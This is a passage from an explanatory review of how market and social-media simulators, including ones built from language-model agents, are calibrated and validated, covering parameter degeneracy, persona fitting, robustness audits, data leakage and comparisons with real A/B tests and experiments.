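Including random candidates helps the search find good regions that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be poor. Gao and colleagues usually needed fewer than five rounds, so they ran the simulator on at most about a fifth of the candidates. They also capped large distances at 1 so that XGBoost would not be fitted to the exact distances of very poor settings. At the chosen setting, the predicted distance was within 10% of the simulated distance for most stocks, but for Vodafone the prediction was 0.15 and the simulated distance was 0.21.

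On Nasdaq and in Hong Kong, the resulting distances were about 10% smaller than those from an older method that maximises a likelihood. The comparison favours the surrogate because only the surrogate was used to search for a small distance.

### Estimating a distribution over parameters

Both methods above return one best setting. Neural density estimation instead returns a probability distribution over settings. By Bayes' rule, the probability of parameters $\theta$ given data $x$ is

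$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is how plausible the builder considers the parameters beforehand. For most simulators nobody can calculate $p(x \mid \theta)$, the chance that a given setting produces exactly the recorded data, but the builder can draw examples from it by running the simulator. A common version of the method draws many settings $\theta_n$ from $p(\theta)$, simulates data $x_n$ from each, and trains a neural network $q$ to minimise

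$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(\theta_n \mid x_n).$$

This penalises the network whenever it gives a low probability to the parameters that produced the data. After training, the builder feeds in the real data and reads off the distribution. An embedding network can first compress a whole day of trading into a short list of numbers, so the builder does not have to choose the summary statistics by hand. Stillman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), from the simulation company Simudyne and the Hong Kong exchange, used both networks in *Deep Calibration of Market Simulations using Neural Density Estimators and Embedding Networks* to fit an exchange simulator to particular periods of trading.

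Most of the cost comes before the network sees any real data, so fitting another day is cheap. He, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Calibration of Multi-Agent Model for Simulating Real-World Stock Trading*, report that a conventional search takes hours for each trading day on an ordinary computer. Their network, DeepCal, estimates the agents' parameters directly from the day's orders and was about as accurate as a search. (Its $KS$ gap was below 0.36, which still allows a visible mismatch.)

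A network trained only on simulated data can give confident but wrong estimates if real markets behave in ways the simulator never does. But a distribution over parameters can show when very different settings fit the data equally well, which a single best setting cannot show.

### Parameter degeneracy

Parameter degeneracy is the situation in which different parameter values fit the same data equally well. Suppose an exchange records 1,000 trades a day in a certain share and wants to know what a new fee would do. Two models match the record exactly:

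| | Trades before the fee | Trades after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 1,000 fee-insensitive trades | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model B: 500 fee-insensitive and 500 fee-sensitive trades | 1,000 | 500 |

The new fee removes every fee-sensitive trade, so the forecasts differ by half the market. Both models fit the observed data with a distance of zero, and ten more years of daily trade counts under the old fee would not separate them. A search could return either model, depending on where it started. If the builder began with no view about the split, a good neural density estimator would give a range of 0 to 1,000 fee-sensitive trades. The exchange could not plan from a forecast that wide, but it would at least know that the split could not be determined from its data.

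The record gives $Y(m, b(m))$, the outcome under the old rules, but the forecast also depends on $b(m')$, the behaviour under the new ones. Data from an earlier fee change would help distinguish the models, because only Model B predicts that trades disappear when the fee rises.

The Chiarella model has a milder form of the same problem. Its momentum traders push the price by $\beta\tanh(\gamma M)$, where $M$ is the recent trend. When the trend is weak, this is almost exactly $\beta\gamma M$, so data from calm months determine only the product $\beta\gamma$. For example, a trend of 1% a month produces a push of 0.20% a month whether $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 10$ or $\beta = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 5$. But in a bubble with a trend of 20% a month, the first pair gives a push of 1.9% and the second 3.0%. A builder who fitted the model only to calm months could not tell which pair to use to forecast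 bubbles.

Gao and colleagues dealt with this by fixing $\gamma$ at 10, and they got similar results with other values. Fixing $\gamma$ makes the search more stable, but the chosen value is then an assumption. They also plotted the distance while changing one parameter at a time and found a single best value for each. Such plots cannot show a trade-off between two parameters, because only one parameter varies at a time.

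*Alleviating Non-identifiability* (2024) uses the term "non-identifiable set" for a region of parameter settings that fit the data equally well. A builder whose search ends there has to pick one setting at random for what-if runs, and it is unlikely to describe the true market. The paper proposes fitting several data series at once, such as prices and trading volumes, because fewer settings will match all of them. In the fee example, this would work if the builder knew that fee-sensitive traders placed, say, smaller orders. If both groups traded the same way until the fee changed, adding more series from before the change would not help distinguish the models.

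He and colleagues also note that different parameter settings can produce similar orders. They assume that traders behave alike in similar economic conditions, and train DeepCal to favor parameters that move with indicators such as producer prices. This narrows the choice, but the assumption could be wrong. They find that the fitted parameters track these indicators, but this is weak evidence about real traders because they trained the network to produce that pattern.

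### Platt and Gebbie's tests

Platt and Gebbie found severe degeneracy in two well-known models of intraday trading. In their first paper, they hoped that fitting a model would show how far high-frequency trading had spread on the Johannesburg exchange, where minimum charges had made it largely unprofitable until late 2013.

The model, by Sandrine Jacob Leal and colleagues, has slow traders that follow either trends or fundamental value, and high-frequency traders that act when the price moves enough. Platt and Gebbie fitted ten of its parameters, using 20 searches of the first kind described above and 10 of the genetic kind. More than half of the 20 searches reached similar distances with very different parameter values. Across the 20 searches, the fitted number of high-frequency traders had a standard deviation of about 4,400, even though its starting values ranged only from 100 to 10,000.

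In the best setting from one method, trend followers changed their orders 17 times as much in response to a price move as in the best setting from the other, while traders who follow value responded only a third as much. Both settings matched the average price and its standard deviation. If an exchange used them to test a rule that discourages trend following, it could get two quite different answers.

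Of the ten parameters, only the small upward drift in the fundamental value and in slow traders' order prices settled on a narrow range. A bad choice of drift could raise the distance above 20 million. Seven others, including the numbers of both kinds of trader, changed it by at most about 5,000 and in no regular pattern, though with five runs per setting, some of that irregularity may be simulation noise. Because five statistics might be too few to determine ten parameters, Platt and Gebbie repeated the test with only four free parameters, and still could not recover the numbers of traders.

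Platt and Gebbie first suspected that the model was at fault, because its slow traders set prices without looking at the order book. In *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), they tried a model by Tobias Preis and colleagues whose traders do look at it. Some of these traders place limit orders around the best prices, and others place market orders. The table combines the two tests.

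| | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Leal model | Drift in prices | Numbers of slow and high-frequency traders; strength of responses to trend and value; randomness in slow traders' order sizes; scale of high-frequency orders |
| Preis model | How far from the best price traders place limit orders; how much that distance grows when demand becomes one-sided | Rates of limit orders, market orders and cancellations; how fast buying pressure shifts |

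(Two further parameters of the Jacob Leal model, which set the randomness in fundamental value and in order prices, had a visible effect on the distance but did not settle.)

There are reasons to doubt the two successful parameter estimates in the Preis model. The two parameters settled only when Platt and Gebbie fixed the other four. The fitted values, about 195 and 19, are also close to the upper limits of their starting ranges, 200 and 20, and the best fit of all six parameters together gave 33 for the second. However, Platt and Gebbie report that the values agree with a clear minimum in a plot of the distance.

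Fitting still improved this model in one respect. In real markets, buy orders tend to follow buy orders for a long time. The model reproduced this pattern with the fitted parameters but not with the original ones, although a wide range of settings would have produced it.

Platt and Gebbie suspect that realistic order matching causes the degeneracy. Other researchers had used the same method to successfully fit simpler models of daily prices. In those models, a formula adds up what traders want and sets the price, so every parameter affects the price directly. In an order book, the price depends on which orders meet. A parameter that sets order prices still affects the market price directly, but others, such as the number of traders, affect it only indirectly. For example, doubling the traders on both sides can leave the midpoint between the best bid and offer roughly unchanged.

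This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody in these studies ran the same traders with and without order matching. Matching cannot be the only cause of degeneracy, because the Chiarella model has no order book and fitting it still cannot separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$. The choice of data probably contributed too. Platt and Gebbie fitted only a price series, whereas a builder with full exchange records could count the orders and cancellations. Platt and Gebbie also acknowledge that their weights favour the mean and standard deviation, that calculating the weights involves a numerically delicate step, and that they studied one share over one short period.

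Platt (2017), in *The Calibration of Financial Agent-Based Models*, concludes from both tests that the troublesome parameters are those that describe traders' behaviour and incentives. Order counts would not determine all of these parameters, because they do not show why a trader placed an order. A forecast of how behaviour will change under a new rule depends on this kind of parameter.

### Fitting language-model populations

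Builders who use language-model agents rarely do a search like the ones above, because each simulation run costs too much. Instead, they usually try to make the agents resemble real people from the start.

The most common way to fit a simulator to data is to build its personas from a census or survey. Drawing age, work and income independently from separate totals would create some retired 20-year-olds. Copying whole records of real respondents, as Törnberg and colleagues did from an election survey, avoids this. But personas with realistic traits may still not answer as real people would.

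Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested this using the World Values Survey answers of over 2,300 Americans. They asked two language models 31 of the survey's questions, once with a persona built from up to eight of the respondent's traits and once without. The table shows how often the models gave the same answer as the respondent.

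| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3% of the time. The personas made no significant difference overall, but accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others. With Qwen, it rose from 36.9% to 39.2% for unemployed people and fell from 39.1% to 37.4% for unskilled workers, although there were only 79 unskilled workers. Both models are small, and larger ones may make better use of a persona. But adding more detail may not help. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated populations moved further from real outcomes as a language model invented more traits for each persona.

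A builder with behaviour logs can instead train the language model on what people did. The training raises

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \text{persona}, h_t, s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an action, $a_t$ is the person's recorded action, $h_t$ is their history and $s_t$ is what the platform showed them. Bougie and colleagues' AlignUSER, described earlier, adds explanations to this kind of training. The agents should then click and share at more realistic rates, at least in situations like those in the logs.

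Reweighting corrects the mix of personas to match the platform's users. If 30% of users are over 50 but only 15% of the personas are, each older persona gets a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.82 (70 divided by 85). The builder could apply these weights to the answers at the end of an opinion poll, but in a simulated social network the agents have to be created in the right proportions before the run starts, because older agents' posts affect what everyone else sees.

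A builder could use all three methods and still forecast the wrong response to a new rule. A census doesn't record what someone would do to gain an audience, and the logs contain only actions taken under the old rules. Reweighting can also hide a mistake, because many mixes of personas produce the same total number of shares. If half of those shares come from people who want others to see a high repost count, hiding the counts could remove that half, as the fee removed half the trades in Model B.

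If the prompt mentions that comments now raise a post's rank, an agent playing a political party's press officer might start writing attacks, because the model's training data includes text about politics. But fitting the agent to posts from before the change provides no evidence on whether it would switch to attacks more or less readily than a real press officer. Logs from an earlier ranking change could provide some evidence if that change rewarded posters in a similar way.

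## How simulated populations are validated

A simulator can fit its data perfectly and still give the wrong forecast, as both models of the trading fee showed. Validation means testing whether a simulator is accurate enough for a stated use, on evidence not used to fit it. For example, a model that predicts daily trading volume to within 10% is accurate enough for planning an exchange's computer capacity, but not for choosing between two fees whose effects differ by 3%.

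### What each kind of evidence can support

The weakest evidence that a simulation is valid is that its output looks right to readers. In their review of the field, Larooij and Törnberg describe a 2022 simulation of Reddit whose builders asked people to tell its conversations from real ones. If people can't, the language model writes convincingly, but a simulator whose agents share posts ten times too often could pass the same test, because each post looks fine on its own. Software also finds consistent differences between human and generated text that people miss. Some researchers use another language model as the judge, although language models tend to favour their own output.

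Matching stylised facts, the regularities that appear across many real datasets, is somewhat stronger evidence. One study in the review checked its simulated network for the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. If people have $\mu$ friends on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then a person picked from one end of a random friendship has on average

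$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

friends. This is above $\mu$ whenever some people have more friends than others. In a network with an average of 10 friends whose links a program draws completely at random, the figure is about 11. A simulator with no model of friendship at all would therefore pass. Other stylised facts are harder to produce by accident, but a stylised fact is still more useful for rejecting a simulator that lacks it than for confirming one that has it.

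A builder can also hide part of the record, such as the last few months, and test whether the simulator predicts it. Ungruh and colleagues did this with four years of music listening. Passing this test supports forecasts only under the current rules. Because of parameter degeneracy, both models of the trading fee would pass until the fee changed.

The strongest evidence for a simulated population is that it correctly predicts the effect of a change its builder did not use to fit it, because only this tests the behavioural response directly. In a small test of this kind, which used artificial first likes and dislikes, OASIS's agents matched people only on the likes.

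A wrong model can still pass validation. Suppose an exchange once raised its fee by one cent and lost 100 of its 1,000 daily trades. In one simulator, 100 trades stop after any increase, while in another, 100 trades stop for every extra cent. Both reproduce the past change correctly, but for a five-cent rise the first forecasts 900 daily trades and the second 500. A model can also pass by luck. If it guessed the direction of each effect at random, it would get three out of three right one time in eight.

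### What published studies have relied on

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers had validated their language-model simulations. They searched the Scopus database on 27 March 2025, found 209 papers, and followed the reference lists of the relevant ones. They kept 35 studies, many of them preprints, in which several language-model agents interact and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. The table shows how many used each kind of validation. Some studies had more than one main method, so the first column adds up to more than 35.

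| | Main method | Supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or a language model | 12 | 2 |
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with similar models | 1 | 3 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |

Subjective evidence was the main evidence in 22 of the studies, and 15 of those relied on it alone. The reviewers usually count resemblance to social patterns as subjective, because most authors argued for it in words without measuring it. The review has no category for predicting the effect of a platform change. The closest studies repeated laboratory experiments, such as bargaining games, with agents in place of people.

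Larooij and Törnberg set three minimum requirements: evidence relevant to the model's purpose, a comparison with human data, and results from several runs. Studies with good data often failed the first requirement. If a model is meant to show what a feed algorithm does, a match in writing style is weak evidence, and the builder should check how agents share posts and form ties. Most studies also reported only one run.

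Cost is one reason. The reviewers price a run of 100 agents over 100 steps, with ten short interactions per agent per step, at $5 on the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1 each run costs $100, so the same exercise costs $100,000. (The review says half a million, which doesn't follow from its own prices.)

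The review concludes that language models may make validation harder, because nobody can trace why a model produced a given action. The simulations are too complicated to isolate a mechanism the way Schelling's model does, and too poorly tested to count as empirical findings. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the simulations may be most useful for developing early ideas. Only one person classified the 35 papers. The search ended in March 2025, so newer studies could have done better. Two groups have since run more demanding tests.

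### Predicting what real users write

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) tested whether a language model can write what a particular person wrote. They collected political posts on X from the first half of 2023 by members of the American and German national parliaments, along with ordinary users' replies. They tested two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They gave one version only a prompt with information about the user, and trained the other on users' real messages (fine-tuning).

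BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a generated reply shares with the real one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score from 0.019 to 0.239 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German ones. A second measure, embedding distance, compares meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are. Fine-tuning reduced this distance from 2.0 to 1.4 in English and from 3.9 to 2.9 in German, so the fine-tuned German replies were still further from the real ones than the English replies were before fine-tuning.

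Münker and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict whether a user would reply to a post, which matters more for the spread of information. It was right about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. Users had answered half the posts in the test, but real users answer very few of the posts they see. Suppose a user answers 10 posts in every 1,000. At the English error rates, the program would correctly predict nearly all 10 replies, but it would also wrongly predict replies to about 28 of the other 990 posts. The simulated user would reply almost four times as often as the real one, unless the builder adjusted the program to predict fewer replies. The researchers also assumed that users had chosen to ignore every post they didn't answer, though users may never have seen many of those posts.

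In a follow-up, *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) defined a task called conditioned comment prediction. A model receives up to 29 earlier posts with one user's replies, then writes that user's reply to a new post. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 3,800 users per language and tested them on 650 other users. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 in English. Distance is a different version of embedding distance that runs from 0 to 2, and length is relative to the real reply.

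| What the model knew about the user | Distance, prompted | Distance, fine-tuned | Length, prompted | Length, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| A biography | 0.513 | 0.407 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A larger language model wrote the biographies from each user's past replies. Given a biography but no fine-tuning, the simulating model wrote replies that were almost five times too long. Many of the simulators described earlier use roughly the same method, putting a persona in the prompt without fine-tuning, and Schwager and colleagues strongly advise against it. Real past replies worked much better, and the predictions kept improving as the researchers added more.

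In the fine-tuned column, training on other users' replies, with no information about the person being simulated, achieved nine-tenths of the total reduction in distance. The model therefore mostly learned what replies on X look like in general, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants a population of distinct people. Its mistakes could also be large. When someone complained about a pointless meeting, the fine-tuned model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job," while the real user laughed and agreed.

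In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made all three models' replies closer to real ones in length but further from them in meaning. A builder who checked only how the comments looked would have concluded that the training had helped.

A simulator could score poorly on single comments, which depend on the writer's mood and on news missing from the model's input, and still correctly forecast the share of hostile replies across a whole population. Neither study tested this, because both predicted one message at a time and the agents never interacted.

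### Rewording a persona

Interaction can also make a simulator's errors worse. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how much results depend on choices that builders rarely think about. One of their two test cases was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Agents played ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version 30 times.

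The researchers gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff, written as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-v3.2.

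*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) repeats and extends the same team's earlier tests. This time GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each choice. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

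| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Agents also played against simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. Against these fixed opponents, switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when the agents played each other. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, likely in part because one defection provokes another, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek. A builder who tested GPT-5.2 agents one at a time would have badly underestimated the format's effect on the group.

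The prisoner's dilemma probably exaggerates the problem, because it offers only two actions and a small change in inclination can change the course of a whole game. Whether a paragraph and a list have the same content is also a matter of judgement, since a list may put more emphasis on winning. But most builders would choose between the two formats without thinking about it.

The team's other test case was closer to a real platform. A hundred agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds on a fixed network. Ye and colleagues measured assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact without regard to each other's views and 1 if they interact only with their own camp. They also measured the share of interactions within a camp. With GPT-5.2, the May study found the following:

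- Making neighbours slightly more alike at the start raised assortativity from 0.142 to 0.247 and then 0.287. The share within camps rose from 46% to 54% and stayed there.
- Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation produced a share of 76%, compared with 69% when opponents held them.
- Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277 and the share from 54% to 57%.
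- Changing how often agents were active, or how many rounds they remembered, made no clear difference.

The researchers treat 50% as the point where an echo chamber begins, so by their measure the least sorted network didn't have one. But there were three camps (for, against and neutral), and if these were of equal size, random mixing would give a share of only 33%. Assortativity in that network was also above zero. In the comparison involving well-connected agents, every network had about the same similarity between neighbours as the middle network in the first comparison. That middle network gave a share of 54%, but the others all gave at least 69%. Redrawing the network therefore seems to have mattered more than which agents were well connected.

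In October the team also varied the persona format in this simulation. GPT-5.2 agents given personas in prose chose the same kind of action as those given bullet points 99.7% of the time, but replied to or reposted the same target only 55.1% of the time. Prose lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the difference between the least and most sorted starting networks in May and over six times the effect of doubling the feed. Someone testing a feed designed to reduce political sorting could easily mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of the feed.

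The two studies also disagree about GPT-5.2. In October, the activity rate had a clear effect and feed size had almost none, the reverse of the May result. Only the later study corrected for the number of comparisons it made, but that alone wouldn't shrink an increase of 0.030 to 0.001. Some difference in setup, or chance, must account for the rest.

### Robustness audits

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation by changing one choice at a time and checking whether the conclusion survives. They sort the choices into three levels:

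- Agent: which language model to use, how to describe each agent's traits and goals, how its beliefs change and what it remembers.
- Interaction: who acts when, what agents can see and do, and how an intervention reaches them.
- System: the network, the feed, the platform's rules, and the size and make-up of the population.

A separate list covers presentation changes that shouldn't affect the results, such as formatting, synonyms or the order of instructions. Stronger claims need more testing. A study that only explores a possibility should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model, while one that recommends a platform change needs the strictest audit.

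Before looking at the results, researchers should write down the claim and what would show that it holds up. They then label it robust, limited in scope, dependent on implementation, or inconclusive. Limited scope means the claim holds only under some realistic social conditions, such as certain kinds of network. Dependence on implementation is worse, because an arbitrary choice, such as using a bullet list, determines the result. By this standard, Ye and colleagues' own finding of stable cooperation among GPT-5.2 agents depends on implementation.

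Auditing every choice would take a lot of work, so the researchers recommend starting with those most likely to affect the claim. That is sensible, but their two studies suggest that these choices are hard to guess.

### When the model has read about the result

A robust result can still be wrong because of data leakage, in which a language model reproduces a known finding from its training data, as it might with Schelling's model. Larooij and Törnberg call this a serious risk for studies that compare simulations with well-known social patterns, since the papers that established those patterns are probably in the training data. A memorised result could stay the same through every change of format in an audit, because the model would match each version to the same training data.

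Builders can test for leakage in several ways:

1. Use events from after the model's training data ends. This is the cleanest test, but it leaves only a short period to study, and it has to start again with each new model.
2. Disguise the case. One study in the review simulated historical wars with the countries' names hidden, then revealed the names to see whether the outcome changed. A large change would suggest that the model was recalling history.
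3. Change the mechanism so that the famous result should disappear. In Schelling's model, a builder could make every agent content with any neighbours. If separate neighbourhoods still formed, the agents would probably be copying the textbook.
4. Describe the study to the model and ask for the outcome without running a simulation. If it answers correctly, a match in the simulation is weak evidence, although the agents may not have used what the model knew.

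Leakage could also have affected the tests on users of X. The English and German posts date from 2023 or earlier and the models came out later, so their training data may include some of the posts. The untrained models' very low scores suggest that they weren't reproducing memorized posts. OASIS's failure with dislikes similarly suggests that its agents weren't copying the published experiment, because they would then have offset an unfair dislike, as the people in it did.

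### Claims within stated bounds

Supporters of these simulations reasonably reply that every method is sensitive to something, including surveys and laboratory experiments, and that researchers deal with this by testing the sensitivity and reporting it. A simulation can get a collective pattern right without predicting what any one person will do. If researchers state which models, prompts and networks they tested, others can rely on the result within those bounds. Ye and colleagues take roughly this position, arguing that claims that hold up in an audit across several leading models deserve more weight than those that don't, though less than evidence from people.

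Predicting collective patterns from imperfect agents relies on individual errors cancelling out, which they do only if they are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 agents each decide whether to share a post. If their errors are independent, the overall sharing rate will typically be off by no more than 1.6 percentage points. But if every agent is also 10 points too likely to share, the rate will be about 10 points too high, however many agents the builder adds. Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share errors of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, one change of format shifted a whole set of games from almost constant cooperation to mostly defection. Averaging over more games wouldn't have shown which result was closer to human behaviour.

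Stating the bounds is also hard, since the same team found different settings to be important in May and in October. The defence works best for modest claims, such as that political sorting can arise without a ranking algorithm, when several models and persona formats all produce that sorting. It can also justify a forecast when the builder has already checked the agents against real people for the same population and rules. Münker and colleagues recommend staying within such a setting, and their German results show that accuracy can drop quickly outside it.

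A new ranking rule falls outside those bounds unless the agents have correctly predicted how users responded to earlier changes in what the platform rewarded. Neither the comment-prediction studies nor the robustness studies tested such predictions.

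## Simulated users against real experiments

A platform that keeps the results of its old A/B tests can check a simulator against them. Its engineers run the simulator on the versions from those tests and see whether simulated users react to the differences as real users did.

### Fifty-five past tests on a food platform

AlignUSER and ContextSim, both from the same team at Woven by Toyota, compared simulated results with real ones on 55 past tests from a large food-recommendation platform. Each test involved thousands of user sessions and compared several recommendation strategies by the average number of pages visited. For ContextSim, Bougie and colleagues created one agent for every user in a test, using only information from before the test began. They ran the agents on each strategy, counted the pages the agents visited, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the simulated and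 real results. Like Kendall's tau, it compares two rankings and is 1 when the orders are identical.

ContextSim agreed with the real results better than SimUSER and other older simulators did. On the same 55 tests, Bougie and colleagues found that AlignUSER also beat SimUSER, and that a version of AlignUSER with a more elaborate memory did best. In the text, they report only this ranking, not the size of the correlations. They didn't compare AlignUSER with ContextSim.

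Nor do they explain which numbers they ranked. If they ranked the average page counts themselves, a high correlation could mean very little, as this invented example shows:

| | Real, version A | Real, version B | Simulated, version A | Simulated, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Test 2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Test 3 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The simulator picks the wrong version in every test, but the Spearman correlation across the six averages is still 0.83 because the simulator correctly predicts that people in Test 3 visit more pages than people in Test 1. With 55 tests that differed this clearly, the correlation would be above 0.999. If the researchers instead ranked the differences between versions, a high correlation would be good evidence that the simulator can pick the better one.

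The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison, but the language models are also unlikely to have read the results in training. The team judged successive simulators on the same 55 tests and mentions none set aside for a final check, so some of its design choices may suit these tests better than new ones.

Page visits are also a short-term proxy. Someone may look through many pages because the food looks good, or because they can't find anything they want to eat. A simulator that matched these tests perfectly would still miss any effects the tests missed, such as restaurants changing their menus once a new strategy reaches everyone.

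Bougie and colleagues then used simulators to choose a recommender's settings and deployed those settings to live users. The table gives averages they report from real logs.

| | Original settings | Chosen by ranking accuracy on old data | Chosen by SimUSER | Chosen by ContextSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing ratio | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| Items liked | 5.44 | 5.52 | 5.80 | 6.12 |
| Share of items liked | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.517 | 0.543 |
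| Page at which users left | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 4.15 |
| Satisfaction | 3.82 | 3.86 | 4.09 | 4.24 |

ContextSim's settings raised the viewing ratio by 13% over the original settings, and people stayed for 29% more pages. Bougie and Watanabe had earlier claimed that tuning a recommender with SimUSER produced a similar improvement in live use.

These gains are hard to assess because the ContextSim researchers don't name the platform or say how many people used each version, for how long, or whether they assigned users at random. If the versions ran one after another, a change of season could account for part of the gain. The figures for the original settings are also oddly close to some in the AlignUSER paper, where simulated users tried a film recommender called MultVAE. Those simulated figures were 0.521, 5.31, 0.452, 3.22 and 3.82, in the order of the table. The ContextSim researchers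 don't explain the resemblance, which may be a coincidence, but readers can't rely on the deployment figures until the researchers publish details of the deployment.

### Adding news to a feed

Li and colleagues compared their OASIS simulation of ways to promote news with a published experiment. They created 15,000 GPT-4o-mini agents, each with a name, age, gender and level of education. In each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment on or repost any of them, or follow an author. The researchers analysed the 13,835 agents that acted at least once.

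An ordinary feed contained about half a news post on average. In two of the test conditions, the program replaced two or four random posts with stories from news organisations such as Reuters. The researchers compared the results with a field experiment that Xudong Yu and colleagues published in 2024, which nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. (Two of the researchers worked on both studies.)

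The YouTube experiment added more news than the simulation did, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by its dose:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{rise in news's share of engagement}}{\text{rise in news's share of the feed}}$$

Both rises are in percentage points.

| | Rise in share of feed | Rise in share of engagement | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two stories added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
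| Simulation, four stories added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |
| YouTube experiment | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |

Agents that picked posts at random would also have come fairly close to the real result. If they ignored what a post was about, news would get the same share of their engagement as it had of their feed, and the efficiency would be exactly 1. The simulation should therefore be judged by how much it improves on 1. The four-story condition is the fairer comparison, because its dose was nearer to YouTube's, and its efficiency of 1.11 is closer to random picking than to the real result. Using that figure to forecast the YouTube experiment would have predicted a rise of 13.4 points, compared with 12.0 for random picking and a real rise of 16.3. The two-story figure gives 15.9, which is much better, but a forecaster would have had no obvious reason to prefer it.

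The two studies also measured different behaviour. On YouTube, watching a news video counted as engagement, whereas the agents had to like, comment, repost or follow. Someone may watch a report about a war without wanting to like it. Dividing by the dose can't correct for this difference, so the similar ratios could partly be coincidence.

The 13,835 agents also behaved more like separate readers than members of a society. They couldn't write posts, and their feeds were drawn at random from a fixed pool, so a story that many agents liked did not spread to more of them. The comparison therefore tests how readers react to extra news, but not how those reactions would affect other readers or what publishers write.

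Li and colleagues also tested what they call upranking, moving the two added stories to first and third place in the feed. Agents then engaged with news 1.62 times per step, compared with 0.23 times when the two stories appeared at random positions and 0.36 times with four stories.

The researchers warn against trusting the size of this effect. In the ordinary feed, 70% of engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts, and a post in first place did equally well whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, because they scroll down from it, but a language model receives the whole feed as one block of text and may give more weight to some parts of a long input than others. Here, a post's rank in the feed was also its place in the prompt, so the researchers can't tell the two effects apart. Shuffling the posts in the prompt and labelling each with its rank could separate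 them. Li and colleagues also say that a test on people should follow, since they know of no comparable human experiment on upranking news.

### Customers who do not buy

A simulator for testing sales methods has to reproduce refusals as well as interest. In the June preprint *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. In 793 of them, the parent went on to pay. These parents were deciding whether to spend their own money, whereas most tests of simulated users rely on people playing an assigned role.

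Chen compared real and simulated customers one message at a time:

1. Pick a point 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through the customer's messages.
2. Give the simulator the customer's profile and the real conversation up to that point, and have it write the next message.
3. Have a language model place both the real message and the simulated one on a scale of resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
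4. Subtract the real score from the simulated one, and average the differences over the conversation.

Because the history is fixed, an early mistake by the simulator can't affect the rest of the conversation. The main test used 374 conversations, 181 of which ended without a purchase. The table shows how often messages fell into two of the stages.

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers, resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
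| Non-buyers, considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Buyers, resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers, considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

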